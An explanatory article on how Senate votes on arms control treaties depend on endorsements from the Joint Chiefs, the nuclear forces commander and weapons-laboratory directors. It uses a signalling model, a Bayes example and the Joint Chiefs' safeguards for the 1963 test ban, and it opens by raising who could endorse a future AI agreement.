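# Military and weapons-laboratory endorsements in US Senate votes on arms control treaties, and who could play that part for an AI agreement

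## Why do senators ask generals and weapons scientists about treaties?

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit, reduce or stop testing their weapons. The US president negotiates these treaties but may ratify one only with the Senate's advice and consent, which takes two thirds of the senators present. Most senators have no training in nuclear strategy or weapons physics, and much of the evidence they would need is secret. Since the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground, they have looked to a small group of officials for a judgement: the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services with their chairman and vice chairman), the general or admiral who commands US nuclear forces, and the directors of the three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. An endorsement is a public statement by one of these officials that a treaty is acceptable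 for national security, and presidents of both parties have worked to get such endorsements.

No president has yet sent the Senate a treaty on artificial intelligence. Such a treaty would need the same two-thirds vote, but senators have no official they are used to asking whether an AI agreement is safe.

### From signature to a two-thirds vote

When all 100 senators vote, approving a treaty takes 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president nearly always needs votes from the other party. If the president's party holds 53 seats and all its senators vote yes, the treaty still needs 14 more votes. Those must come from senators who mostly opposed the president's election and who will want a reason to vote yes other than the president's word.

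Failure at this stage can waste years of diplomacy. *The politics of arms control treaty ratification*, a book of case studies from the Henry L. Stimson Center and Pepperdine University, cites the Treaty of Versailles and SALT II, the second US–Soviet agreement on long-range nuclear weapons, as examples. President Carter shelved SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the full Senate never voted on it.

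A treaty is signed before it reaches the Senate. Signing commits the president to seek approval and obliges the country, in the meantime, not to defeat the treaty's purpose, as Ericson (1988) explained in *Reviewing the U.S.-Soviet INF Treaty*. Ericson wrote this guide for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, as the Senate prepared to consider a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the later steps. The treaty goes first to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may recommend approval, recommend rejection, report it without a recommendation, or take no action. The committee has no deadline. Unlike a bill, which expires at the end of each two-year Congress, a treaty can stay in committee for decades.

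If the committee reports the treaty, senators may in principle amend its text line by line. Usually they agree to skip that step and go straight to the resolution of ratification, which gives the Senate's consent. They can attach conditions to the resolution by simple majority, and only the final vote needs two thirds. Some conditions change what the treaty requires, and the other country must accept those before the treaty can take effect. Others bind only the president, for instance by stating how the United States interprets an unclear term. Ericson describes conditions as what the Senate demands in return for its consent. A senator who has heard a general express concern about a risk can therefore try to write a remedy into the resolution. Steps that the United States promises to take on its own to offset a treaty's risks, such as funding laboratories, are called safeguards.

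Filibusters, the usual tool of a Senate minority, matter little in treaty votes because it takes 41 senators to sustain one and only 34 to defeat the treaty outright.

Three Senate committees hear witnesses on arms control treaties. Foreign Relations is formally responsible for reviewing them, and its members question the negotiators, other executive branch officials, and outside experts. The Armed Services and Intelligence committees cannot send a treaty to the floor, but they have typically carried out informal reviews of their own. Generals and weapons scientists are most familiar with Armed Services, which oversees military and nuclear weapons programmes and questions senior officers before the Senate confirms them. The Intelligence Committee oversees the agencies that would monitor the other side, and it takes most of its evidence in closed session. The same military chief may well appear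 before more than one committee on the same treaty.

### The chiefs and the commander of nuclear forces

The Joint Chiefs have eight members today: the chairman, the vice chairman, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. The group was smaller during the earlier treaty debates. Under the U.S. Code section *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (2024), they advise the president, the Secretary of Defense and the National Security Council. Any member may also make recommendations to Congress on defence matters, which matters a good deal for treaties. The member must first inform the Secretary of Defense but does not need permission.

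They know more than a senator does about war plans and how forces compare. The chairman reviews contingency plans, compares US and allied forces with those of possible enemies, and each year sends the two Armed Services committees a mostly classified assessment of military risk. When a treaty would cap missiles or bombers, the chairman and colleagues can work out whether the existing plans would still succeed with the smaller number, which a senator could not tell from the treaty's limits alone.

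The president appoints the chiefs and the Senate confirms them. The chairman's term is four years, but the president can end it early. President Trump dismissed General CQ Brown as chairman in February 2025, less than halfway through Brown's term. Congress has since required a president who removes a chief early to notify it within five days and give the reason, as a newer text of the U.S. Code's *Joint Chiefs of Staff* chapter shows. The requirement does not limit the president's power to remove chiefs.

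Most of the chiefs run a service, and a treaty may take away ships, aircraft or missiles that the service operates and fought to fund. The chiefs can also gain, since a treaty may limit a threat that they would otherwise have to spend money to counter.

The commander of US Strategic Command commands the country's nuclear forces and is not one of the chiefs. Before 1992, the nearest equivalent was the head of Strategic Air Command. A nuclear order would go from the president through the Secretary of Defense to the commander of Strategic Command, who would carry it out. The chairman passes messages along this chain but has no command authority. The commander's role therefore provides firsthand knowledge of things the chiefs learn from others, such as how many submarines are fit to sail and what each weapon is for. As with the chiefs, the president nominates the commander and the Senate confirms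 the choice. Senators approved the latest commander, Vice Admiral Richard Correll, by voice vote in late 2025, as DefenseScoop (2025) reported.

Correll's written answers before the hearing, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, openly show a commander's interests. Senators asked Correll to commit to supporting full funding for new nuclear forces, including a sea-launched cruise missile, and Correll agreed in one word. Correll also described spending 6–7 per cent of the defence budget on nuclear forces as modest. These answers aren't improper, since the commander has to keep old missiles and submarines working until new ones arrive, and a treaty that put the replacements in doubt would make that job harder.

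### The promise to give personal views

At confirmation, the Senate Armed Services Committee tries to make officers less likely to echo the president, to whom they owe their posts. Its chairman reads each military nominee a standard list of yes-or-no questions, including one on whether they will give Congress their personal views "even if your views differ from the Administration". General Dan Caine agreed to do so in April 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nomination of Lieutenant General John D. Caine*, 2026), and Vice Admiral Richard Correll agreed to nearly the same words that October (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Consider the Nomination of Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll*, 2025). Both also promised to testify when the committee asked and to protect witnesses and briefers from reprisal.

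The promise covers only what an officer says when a senator asks, so an officer may keep a doubt private until someone asks the right question. An officer can also keep the promise while telling a senator very little. Correll's hearing came the morning after President Trump vowed to restart nuclear weapons testing, and senators wanted to know what the nominee thought of it. Defense One's *STRATCOM nominee takes heat hours after Trump’s nuclear-test bombshell* (2025) quotes Correll as replying that the commander's role would be to provide military advice, and that Correll looked forward to working with the committee on the question. Caine, as chairman, has been similarly reserved. In a CNN story that KRDO carried, a Joint Staff spokesman said the chairman gives the president and other leaders a full range of options, and does so confidentially.

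### The laboratory directors

The government owns Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California, but contractors run them and employ their directors. The Department of Energy awards the contract, and the winning company names the director. Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research organisation Battelle, won the Los Alamos contract in 2018. The American Institute of Physics reported soon after the award that Triad had chosen Thom Mason as director. Mason is also Triad's chief executive. As a result of this arrangement, a director answers to a corporate board and also reports to the Secretary of Energy and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department in charge of warheads, according to the National Academies' *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering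 at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013).

Senators do not confirm the laboratory directors, so they have no confirmation hearing at which to ask for the promise about personal views. They can instead use the written judgement each director gives every year on whether the weapons work.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992. It relies instead on stockpile stewardship, a programme of experiments, inspection and computing that keeps old warheads reliable. The U.S. Code's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress* requires each laboratory head and the commander of Strategic Command to assess every weapon type for which they are responsible. A red team that includes experts from the other two laboratories must challenge each laboratory's findings. The officials report to the Secretary of Energy or the Secretary of Defense by 1 December.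 They must say whether any underground nuclear test is necessary to settle a problem, and if so, which test and why nothing else would do. The two secretaries may add comments, but they must pass the reports to the president "without change" by 1 February. The president has until 15 March to send them to Congress. If the president misses that deadline, the laboratory heads and the commander must brief the defence committees by the end of March.

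The laboratory directors' annual reports are unusually useful to a senator weighing a ban on testing. Every year, whether or not a treaty is pending, the directors have to say whether a nuclear test is needed, which is the central technical question, and no cabinet secretary can soften their answer before it is delivered. The reports are classified, so the public learns about them mostly from testimony, such as that of Bruce Tarter, then director of Livermore, to the Armed Services Committee in October 1999. Tarter (1999), *Stockpile Stewardship and a Comprehensive Test Ban*, describes how Livermore's staff gather physics, engineering, chemistry and materials data on each weapon and put the results through internal review. The annual round completed in December 1998 concluded that no nuclear test was required at that time.

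The same testimony shows that the directors had a stake in the treaty. A test ban takes away the laboratories' oldest tool, nuclear testing, but also makes the laboratories hard to do without, because the country then depends on their computers and experiments. Tarter told senators that the programme had received less money than requested in every year of its existence, and that good staff were becoming harder to recruit and keep. This may all have been true, but it was also a request for funds, and a listener with no background in weapons physics would struggle to separate the technical judgement from the request.

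### Serving and retired witnesses

Serving officials testify after the president has signed the treaty, when supporting it is already their administration's policy. The chiefs have usually given their views in private during the negotiations. Once the president has decided, the norms of civilian control push them to support the treaty, or at least not to campaign against it. An officer who thinks the treaty is a mistake can say so if a senator asks, but may suffer for it. More often, such an officer will support the treaty while naming things the country should do alongside it. The laboratory directors are slightly freer because they work for a contractor, though the government sets the terms of that contractor's work.

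Retired officers, former defence secretaries and former laboratory directors no longer answer to a superior, so they can attack a treaty that their successors support, or vouch for one when people suspect that the serving chiefs had no choice but to back it. But their knowledge becomes dated after they leave, and they no longer routinely see current war plans and intelligence. They also have no duty to take a public position on a treaty, so those who do tend to feel strongly, and some by then have ties to a company, a campaign or an advocacy group. There is only one serving chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but there are so many former officials that both a president and a treaty's opponents can generally find a few who agree with them.

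### The two questions

Whoever the witness is, senators' questions about an arms control treaty are mostly about whether the United States could detect cheating in time and whether it would still be safe if both sides complied.

Monitoring a treaty means collecting evidence by satellite, seismometer or inspector, and is largely the job of the intelligence agencies. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the other side is complying. Since no one can promise to catch every violation, the practical test is whether the United States would detect a violation that mattered early enough to respond before the cheater gained by it. Senators ask generals because how much a violation matters is a military question. A few dozen hidden missiles may change little when each side keeps thousands of warheads, so slow detection is tolerable, but the same number could be dangerous if a treaty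 has cut both sides to a few hundred. Laboratory scientists have a similar role with a test ban, since they can judge what another country might learn from an explosion too small to detect.

Senators need to know what the United States would give up under a treaty and whether it would still be safe if both sides complied fully. For limits on missiles and bombers, the chiefs and the commander of nuclear forces have to say whether the permitted force can still carry out its missions. For a test ban, the laboratory directors have to say whether warheads will stay reliable without explosive testing. Tarter said the stewardship programme had "an excellent chance" of keeping them reliable if it had strong and lasting support, but that this was "not a sure thing". A senator who was certain that seismometers would detect any Russian test could still vote no because of that answer.

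## How can an endorsement change a senator's vote?

A president who sends the Senate a treaty knows much more about it than most senators do, but also wants them to approve it. Senators have to work out how much of the president's confidence comes from the evidence. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show how someone else with the same information can help them. The paper aims to explain how presidents known for favouring disarmament get treaties approved at all. It concludes that these presidents concede more to win approval, and it calls the extra concessions the ratification premium.

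The endorser in their model is a senator. The reasoning carries over to generals and laboratory directors only in part.

### The president, the endorser and the pivotal senator

The president negotiates the treaty. The pivotal senator is the one whose vote decides whether it reaches two thirds. The endorser is another senator, a defence specialist who knows as much as the president about the adversary. All three weigh military strength against everything else the country could spend its resources on:

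$$U_i(m_D) = (1 - m_D) + \gamma_i \, \frac{m_D}{m_D + m_F}$$

$U_i$ is how satisfied person $i$ is with the outcome. $m_D$ is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and $m_F$ is the adversary's share. The first term is what remains for use at home. The fraction in the second term is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing for abroad, which grows as its military effort grows relative to the adversary's. The weight $\gamma_i$ (gamma) is how much person $i$ cares about that competition, which is a lot for hawks and little for doves.

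To take an invented example, suppose the United States devotes 20 per cent of its resources to the military and its adversary 10 per cent, and a treaty would cut each figure by five percentage points. The table gives the value of $U$ for a hawk and a dove.

| | No treaty | Both sides cut | Only the United States cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk ($\gamma$ = 0.9) | 1.400 | 1.525 | 1.390 |
| Dove ($\gamma$ = 0.625) | 1.217 | 1.319 | 1.225 |

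The hawk and the dove both do best if both sides cut. But the hawk would rather have no treaty than one the adversary breaks, while the dove would rather have the broken treaty. This dove thinks 15 per cent is the right level of military effort even if the adversary stays at 10, and so welcomes the treaty as an excuse to cut.

Kreps and colleagues call the world "good" if the adversary will keep the treaty and "bad" if it won't. This depends on the adversary's aims and trustworthiness and on how well the United States can monitor compliance. The president and the endorser know whether the world is good or bad, but the pivotal senator can only estimate the odds. The president proposes a treaty, the endorser backs it or stays silent, and the senator votes. If the treaty fails, the president is hurt politically, and senators from the other party may benefit.

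### Why senators doubt a dove and believe a hawk

A president with the hawk's preferences in the table would sign only in the good world, so the signature is evidence that the treaty is safe. Kreps and colleagues call the endorser's signal "superfluous" in such cases in their mathematical supplement. A president with the dove's preferences would sign in either world, so the pivotal senator learns nothing from the signature, even if the dove is honest and right about the treaty.

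This argument is a version of the saying that only Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could go to China. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, points out that it depends on leaders knowing more than the people who judge them. If the audience is equally well informed, a hawk is no more persuasive than anyone else. A senator who has spent years on the Intelligence Committee should therefore care less about the president's reputation, and about endorsements, than a colleague who works mainly on farm policy.

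An endorser can vouch for a dovish president's treaty as long as the endorser would not back it if it were unsafe. Kreps and colleagues think it reasonable to assume this of defence specialists in Congress, who tend to be more hawkish than other members. But a hawkish endorser may also refuse to back some safe treaties because the cuts go too deep. A dovish president with nothing else to offer must therefore choose between a modest treaty, which the hawk will endorse and the Senate will certainly approve, and one with deeper cuts and no endorsement, which the pivotal senator has to reject some of the time. If the Senate always approved such treaties, a dovish president could get the same text approved even when it was unsafe.

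### Why a paid endorsement still carries information

The president can avoid this choice by offering the endorser a side payment, something it values that lies outside the treaty. Kreps and colleagues show that the endorsement can still be credible even when everyone can see that the endorser got something for it, because the endorser demands more to back an unsafe treaty than a safe one.

Suppose, continuing with invented numbers, that the endorser is a senator from the opposing party who has the hawk's preferences and values denying the president a victory at 0.2. Defeating the treaty is then worth 1.400 plus 0.2, or 1.600, to the endorser. A safe treaty is worth 1.525, so the endorser needs a payment of at least 0.075 to support it. An unsafe treaty is worth 1.390, which raises the minimum payment to 0.210. If the president secures the endorsement for 0.08, the pivotal senator can infer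 that the treaty is safe, because the endorser would have refused that payment for an unsafe one. A payment above 0.210 would secure the endorsement whether or not the treaty was safe. In the solution that Kreps and colleagues give, the pivotal senator takes so large a payment as a bad sign and votes no.

The president could make an offer to the pivotal senator instead of the endorser, but it would usually have to be larger. The senator doesn't know whether the treaty is safe, so the offer would have to be so large that no president with an unsafe treaty would match it. The endorser already knows, and needs only enough to prefer a safe treaty to none.

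The inference works only if the pivotal senator can see the payment. It works best if that senator gains nothing from the payment, since otherwise a president could use it to buy the deciding vote for a bad treaty. Kreps and colleagues reason that a favour unrelated to defence would look unseemly and would undercut the endorser's claim to be judging national security. Military spending that the treaty does not limit is the natural choice. President Carter offered it for SALT II, and President Obama offered it for New START.

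Polarisation increases the payment a president must make to win an endorsement. If the value the endorser places on defeating the president rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the minimum payment for a safe treaty rises from 0.075 to 0.125. The dovish president in the table gains about 0.102 from a safe treaty, so would give up the treaty rather than make that payment. Polarisation also widens the gap in hawkishness between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator. More presidents then count as doves, and they have to make larger payments and can get only smaller cuts approved. Kreps and colleagues add that partisanship and hawkishness are very hard to tell apart from outside, because a moderately hawkish partisan behaves exactly like a more hawkish senator with no party motive. They expect some presidents to respond by avoiding the Senate and making executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds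 vote.

### When the endorser is an officer or a laboratory director

Kreps and colleagues leave the Joint Chiefs out of their model. They consider the chiefs' backing necessary for approval but "not always sufficient", and they study what presidents have to give beyond whatever the chiefs received. Several parts of the argument change if the endorser is an officer or a laboratory director.

An officer can't vote on a treaty and has no group of colleagues who have agreed to follow. Kreps and colleagues note that presidents can often appoint like-minded officers, but a president seen as a dove has a reason to appoint hawks instead. Goldfien observes that elected doves often bring hawkish advisers into government to reassure the public. A hawkish officer's endorsement would be worth more to such a president but harder to get.

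A senator outside the president's party can oppose the treaty, and voters at home may approve. Senators know that serving military chiefs are under pressure to support it, so they expect the chiefs to endorse it.

What a service chief receives for an endorsement may also be hidden. Newspapers tend to report a senator's demand for a larger defence budget, but a service chief can agree to accept a new bomber in a closed meeting long before the treaty is signed. If the pivotal senator can't tell how much the chief received, the senator can't use the amount to judge whether the treaty is safe. Even a known amount would reveal little if the officer or laboratory director cared far more about the budget than about the treaty, because they would ask for nearly as much for endorsing a safe treaty as for an unsafe one.

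Finally, "good" in the model means that the adversary will comply, but these officials often answer a narrower question. For example, a laboratory director's assurance that warheads will stay reliable without tests does not settle whether the adversary will comply.

### Expected and unexpected support

In the model, the endorser never backs an unsafe treaty. Real endorsers make mistakes and have loyalties, so the effect of their support depends on how often they would have given it even if the treaty were unsafe. That effect can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

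The numbers in this example are invented. A senator thinks a treaty is 60 per cent likely to be safe and needs to be 75 per cent sure to vote yes. That threshold makes sense if the senator thinks an unsafe treaty would do three times as much harm as a safe one would do good. One possible endorser is agreeable and backs 95 per cent of safe treaties but also 80 per cent of unsafe ones. The other is a sceptic who backs 70 per cent of safe treaties and only 10 per cent of unsafe ones.

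In a hypothetical set of 100 treaties like this one, 60 are safe and 40 are unsafe. The agreeable endorser backs 57 of the safe treaties and 32 of the unsafe ones, so 57 of the 89 endorsed treaties, or 64 per cent, are safe. The sceptic backs 42 safe treaties and 4 unsafe ones, so 42 of the 46 endorsed treaties, or 91 per cent, are safe. The same calculation gives the senator's belief after a refusal.

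| Endorser | Chance of a yes | Belief after a yes | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 89% | 64% | 27% |
| Sceptic | 46% | 91% | 33% |

The sceptic's endorsement puts the senator well above the 75 per cent needed to vote yes, while the agreeable endorser's leaves the senator below it. But a refusal from the agreeable endorser does more damage than one from the sceptic, because someone who backs nearly everything must have had a strong reason to refuse.

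That damage can take away votes the president already had. A second senator starts out 80 per cent confident and plans to vote yes. The agreeable endorser's support would raise this senator's confidence only to 83 per cent, while a refusal would cut it to 50 per cent and lose the vote. A president may therefore work very hard for an endorsement that everyone expects and that changes few minds, because going without it would be disastrous.

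The imbalance arises because a senator who updates correctly can't expect, on average, to end up more or less confident than before. A senator who expected such a change should already have changed the estimate. So if an endorsement is very likely, it can raise confidence only slightly, and the unlikely refusal has to lower it a lot.

Myers (1998) made a similar point about foreign policy advisers in *When biased advice is a good thing*. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to danger in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Myers built on 1985 work by the political scientist Randall Calvert, and Goldfien traces the argument about hawks to the same work.

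The American public also seems to respond more to military opposition than to military backing, at least on whether to go to war. *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013) describes a survey experiment that James Golby, Kyle Dropp and Peter Feaver ran with 5,500 adults for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Military opposition lowered support for using force abroad by 7 percentage points, while military backing raised it by only 3. Senators have more information and stronger party ties than survey respondents, so these figures may not hold for treaty votes.

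### Bargaining before signature

If the chiefs usually endorse treaties, that may be because they have already got what they wanted. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, argued that the hardest bargaining over arms control often takes place inside the US government, before there is a treaty to vote on. The White House, the State Department and the Pentagon all have to accept the American negotiating position. The military has considerable influence at this stage, because the treaty affects its programmes and because presidents believe the Senate will not approve a treaty the chiefs oppose. It can insist that a proposal not restrict certain weapons, or that the president fund others in return. By the time of the hearings, the chiefs are satisfied and, in Miller's phrase, "free to take the high ground".

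Miller's evidence includes treaties that presidents did not pursue. In 1963, Kennedy gave up on banning all nuclear tests because the chiefs would not support it, and settled for a ban that allowed underground testing. Nixon did not seek a ban on missiles with multiple warheads, in part because the Secretary of Defense and the chiefs opposed one and he would have had to concede too much to win their consent. The second case is less certain because Miller relies on a journalist's account and the memoir of Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, and acknowledges that Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, blamed the Soviets instead.

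If Miller is right, a count of the chiefs' endorsements badly understates their influence, because most treaties they would have opposed never reach the Senate, and the ones that do have already been changed to suit them. A senator who understands this can take some comfort when the president submits a treaty, and will learn little more when the chairman testifies in its favour. The chiefs' reasons for being satisfied also matter. A service that has secured its new submarine may stop objecting without becoming more confident that the other side will comply.

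The early bargain doesn't always hold. Miller notes that officials who lose the internal argument can take their case to Congress or the public, and that presidents usually have to give such critics something in return for their public support. Such open dissent would correspond to the rare refusal in the Bayes example. Miller also thought that any treaty that survived all this bargaining would have to be modest, which is a drawback for a president who wants deep cuts.

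### Experts as cover

The discussion so far applies if senators listen to experts to find out whether a treaty is safe. But most senators may instead decide on other grounds, such as party, ideology or their voters' views, and then look for an expert who agrees. The endorsement then makes a yes vote less politically risky without changing what the senator believes, because the senator can answer critics by pointing to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

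A speech by Senator Arlen Specter, a Republican who supported the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, is some evidence for this view. According to the Congressional Record (1999), Specter told the Senate a few days before the vote that John Warner, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, had assured party colleagues that the evidence was adequate to justify voting no. When Specter asked him about the opposite case, Warner agreed that the evidence was also adequate to justify voting yes, depending on how one looked at it. Specter told this story while Warner was in the chamber, and concluded that the choice was "essentially a political question".

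But Specter had also tested an endorser, much as the information view would predict. He asked General Hugh Shelton, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether serving under President Clinton had influenced the general's favourable opinion of the treaty. Shelton replied that his views were honest, and that an officer who did not want to state views he did not hold could always retire. A senator who wanted only political cover would have had little reason to ask. However, Specter had already announced support for the treaty, so the answer could not have won a new vote.

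Political cover is useful only if somebody is paying attention. Kreps and colleagues cite a Pew survey from December 2010, shortly before the Senate voted on New START, in which 83 per cent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Senators who needed protection probably needed it more from activists, donors and primary opponents than from the average voter. A general's endorsement may not persuade those people. *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (Guisinger and Saunders, 2016) reports nine survey experiments on international issues. Even generic experts or experts from the other side could shift opinion on the least polarised issues, but only messages with a party label did so on the most polarised.

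The two explanations are hard to separate by watching how senators behave. Calvert showed that a perfectly rational decision-maker may sometimes seek out advice that favours an existing view. The first senator in the Bayes example is in that position. Neither answer from the agreeable endorser can change this senator's vote, so the only adviser worth hearing is the sceptic, who will refuse to back the treaty 54 per cent of the time. A reporter who saw a doubtful senator consult only doubters and then usually vote no might reasonably conclude that the senator was looking for an excuse. Senators who publicly leaned one way and then voted the other after an expert spoke would be better evidence, particularly if they voted against their party.

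## What did the Joint Chiefs ask for in return for backing the 1963 test ban?

The Joint Chiefs endorsed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on condition that the United States adopt four safeguards. The treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed on 5 August 1963, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground. President Kennedy's bargain with the chiefs is easier to follow than most because they wrote down what they wanted and their once-secret papers are now public. Presidents have offered updated versions of the safeguards with later testing treaties, including the full ban that the Senate rejected in 1999.

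### A smaller ban than Kennedy wanted

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated. When Kennedy took office in 1961, the chiefs wanted to resume testing because they thought the pause was holding back weapons development, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union resumed tests that September, and the United States followed two weeks later.

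By early 1963 the administration was seeking a ban on all tests, but underground explosions are hard to tell from earthquakes. American negotiators had earlier reported studies suggesting that a cheater could cut a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of 100 or more by exploding it in a huge cavity. The National Academies recount that opponents of a ban seized on this finding. In March, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators that the United States would settle for seven inspections on Soviet territory (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Test Ban Negotiations and Disarmament*, 1963). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three.

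In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs concluded that a full ban would endanger national security unless it had adequate on-site verification and also let both sides keep testing below the size that monitors could detect, which would have made it only a partial ban.

Miller blames the chiefs' opposition for Kennedy's retreat to a limited ban. An official history of the US arms control agency, held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025), attributes it more simply to stalled talks on underground tests. Both obstacles probably mattered. Even if Khrushchev had accepted seven inspections, Kennedy would still have had to send the Senate a treaty that the chiefs opposed. He discussed their opposition and the coming debate in Congress on a tape from 9 July, before there was a text to sign, according to the John F. Kennedy Presidential Library's *John F. Kennedy Library releases 1963 Presidential Recording*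 (2007).

On 21 July, while Averell Harriman was still negotiating in Moscow, Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara met colleagues to discuss how the agreement would fare in Congress. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) shows that they talked about how much notice a country should give before withdrawing. The treaty required three months' notice.

### How the chiefs came to accept the treaty

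In their *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963), the Joint Chiefs of Staff still considered even a limited ban "militarily disadvantageous" and concluded that only overriding non-military reasons could justify it. The memorandum sets out six criteria for such a treaty. Two concerned the military balance: that the United States would not lose ground by giving up tests above ground, and that the Soviet Union would not gain much by testing in secret. The chiefs had "reasonable doubt" that the proposed treaty would meet either of these.

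Four weeks later they endorsed it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12* has four criteria:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, a significant lead in any militarily important area of nuclear technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance.
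- The United States must be able to withdraw quickly and without complications.
- If the treaty does not fully satisfy the tests on Soviet leads and cheating, it must bring adequate advantages elsewhere.

The last of these let the chiefs accept a treaty they would have rejected on military grounds alone. In July, they had also treated continued underground testing and readiness to resume atmospheric tests as criteria for judging the treaty. In August, they called these a closely related matter and listed them among the safeguards instead. This made a deal much easier, because Kennedy could promise both without reopening talks with Moscow.

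The chiefs then compared the two sides' weapons technology and asked what would happen if both kept the treaty.

| Area | Who led in 1963 | Effect of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Very large bombs | Soviet Union | The United States could not catch up |
| Small battlefield weapons | Probably the United States | The Soviet Union could probably catch up through underground tests |
| Missile defence | Soviet Union | Both sides could build a system, but a less effective one |

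On these findings, the treaty would preserve the main Soviet lead and leave the American one open to challenge. The chiefs accepted this partly because they had never put much value on the very largest bombs, and partly because the United States had more weapons and more ways to deliver them, which put it clearly ahead in its overall ability to fight a strategic nuclear war.

The Joint Chiefs had become less worried about Soviet cheating. In July they had listed tests that the Soviet Union could probably get away with, such as an occasional explosion of up to 20 kilotons high above a remote part of the southern hemisphere. In August they judged that secret tests in space would be costly and difficult, and that tests in the air or under water would run a fairly high risk of detection, depending on their size. They also judged that any gains from cheating would be minor if the United States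 maintained adequate safeguards.

The chiefs supported the treaty because, they wrote, its possible political benefits offset its technological disadvantages. They hoped it would deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce world tension. In *Letter from Gen. Taylor to Rusk, July 27*, their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor (1963), had asked the Secretary of State how the treaty would affect world tension and the Communist split, and had said the chiefs hoped to finish their study by 14 August, in time for the hearings. The State Department knew more than the chiefs about relations between Moscow and Beijing, so a senator who trusted the chiefs on bomb design had no particular reason to trust them on that subject.

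Pressure from above may also have played a part. In an official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff for 1961–1964, Walter Poole writes that civilian leaders saw winning the service chiefs' support for the treaty as one of Taylor's main achievements. The service chiefs tended to see Taylor as the administration's representative to them. In May 1963 the White House had announced that it was replacing the head of the Navy and would extend the term of the Air Force chief, General Curtis LeMay, by only one year. The remaining chiefs could see that dissent might shorten their own tenure, but both men had clashed with McNamara over other matters, so the announcement is not evidence that anyone threatened the chiefs over the test ban.

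LeMay's testimony is the best evidence that the signing itself affected the chiefs' advice. Senators Barry Goldwater and Strom Thurmond, both reserve generals, asked what the chiefs would have advised if the treaty had still been only a proposal. NZPA-Reuter's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reported that LeMay replied, "I think I would recommend against it". The other three service chiefs had not considered the question but thought they would probably have supported the treaty anyway. So LeMay's endorsement meant that once the president had signed the treaty, ratifying it was better than rejecting it, which is a weaker claim than that the treaty was a good idea.

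### The four safeguards

The chiefs' most serious worry was that the treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West, and that Americans and their allies would think the danger had passed and stop paying for defence. All four safeguards were promises to keep spending, but each also dealt with a more specific risk.

The chiefs asked for a "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests, which would let the United States keep improving its weapons while the Soviet Union tried to catch up in smaller ones. The weapons laboratories benefited most, along with the services that wanted new warheads. In the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963) quotes the administration's promise to expand the underground programme beyond what it had planned for fiscal year 1964.

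**Laboratories.** The chiefs wanted modern facilities and research programmes that would attract and keep good scientists, who might leave if they had too little to test. Kennedy had made the same point about an earlier proposal to prepare for tests without holding them. A letter to the president in the Congressional Record's *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* (1963) quotes his view that top scientists would not go on preparing an experiment that might never take place. The chiefs had noted in July that enough underground testing would help to keep scientists, so the laboratories stood to gain from the tests as well as from the facilities and programmes.

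**Readiness to test in the atmosphere.** The chiefs wanted the United States to stay ready to test so that the Soviet Union could not suddenly abandon the treaty and carry out a long series of tests before the United States could respond. Rusk had already promised this readiness in March, so the chiefs were partly asking for something they were likely to get anyway. George Kistiakowsky, a former White House science adviser, doubted that speed mattered so much, since a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop. The laboratories and the military units that would conduct the tests were likely to benefit.

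The Joint Chiefs asked for better monitoring, which would make secret tests riskier and tell the United States more about Soviet and Chinese nuclear work. The improvements meant more money and equipment for the intelligence agencies. Some of this work was already under way, and the first satellites built to detect nuclear explosions were about to launch. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, testified that a country would have to keep secret atmospheric tests below one kiloton to be reasonably sure of hiding them.

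These promises were partly insurance against Soviet cheating and partly concessions to win support for the treaty. Readiness to resume testing and the ability to detect violations would be most valuable if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. More underground tests and stronger laboratories would benefit the institutions whose support was sought, even if the Soviet Union complied. Hardly anyone at the hearings questioned the need for the safeguards, although FAS noted that some technical witnesses doubted that the test ban in itself required much extra activity.

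### Generals and scientists who disagreed

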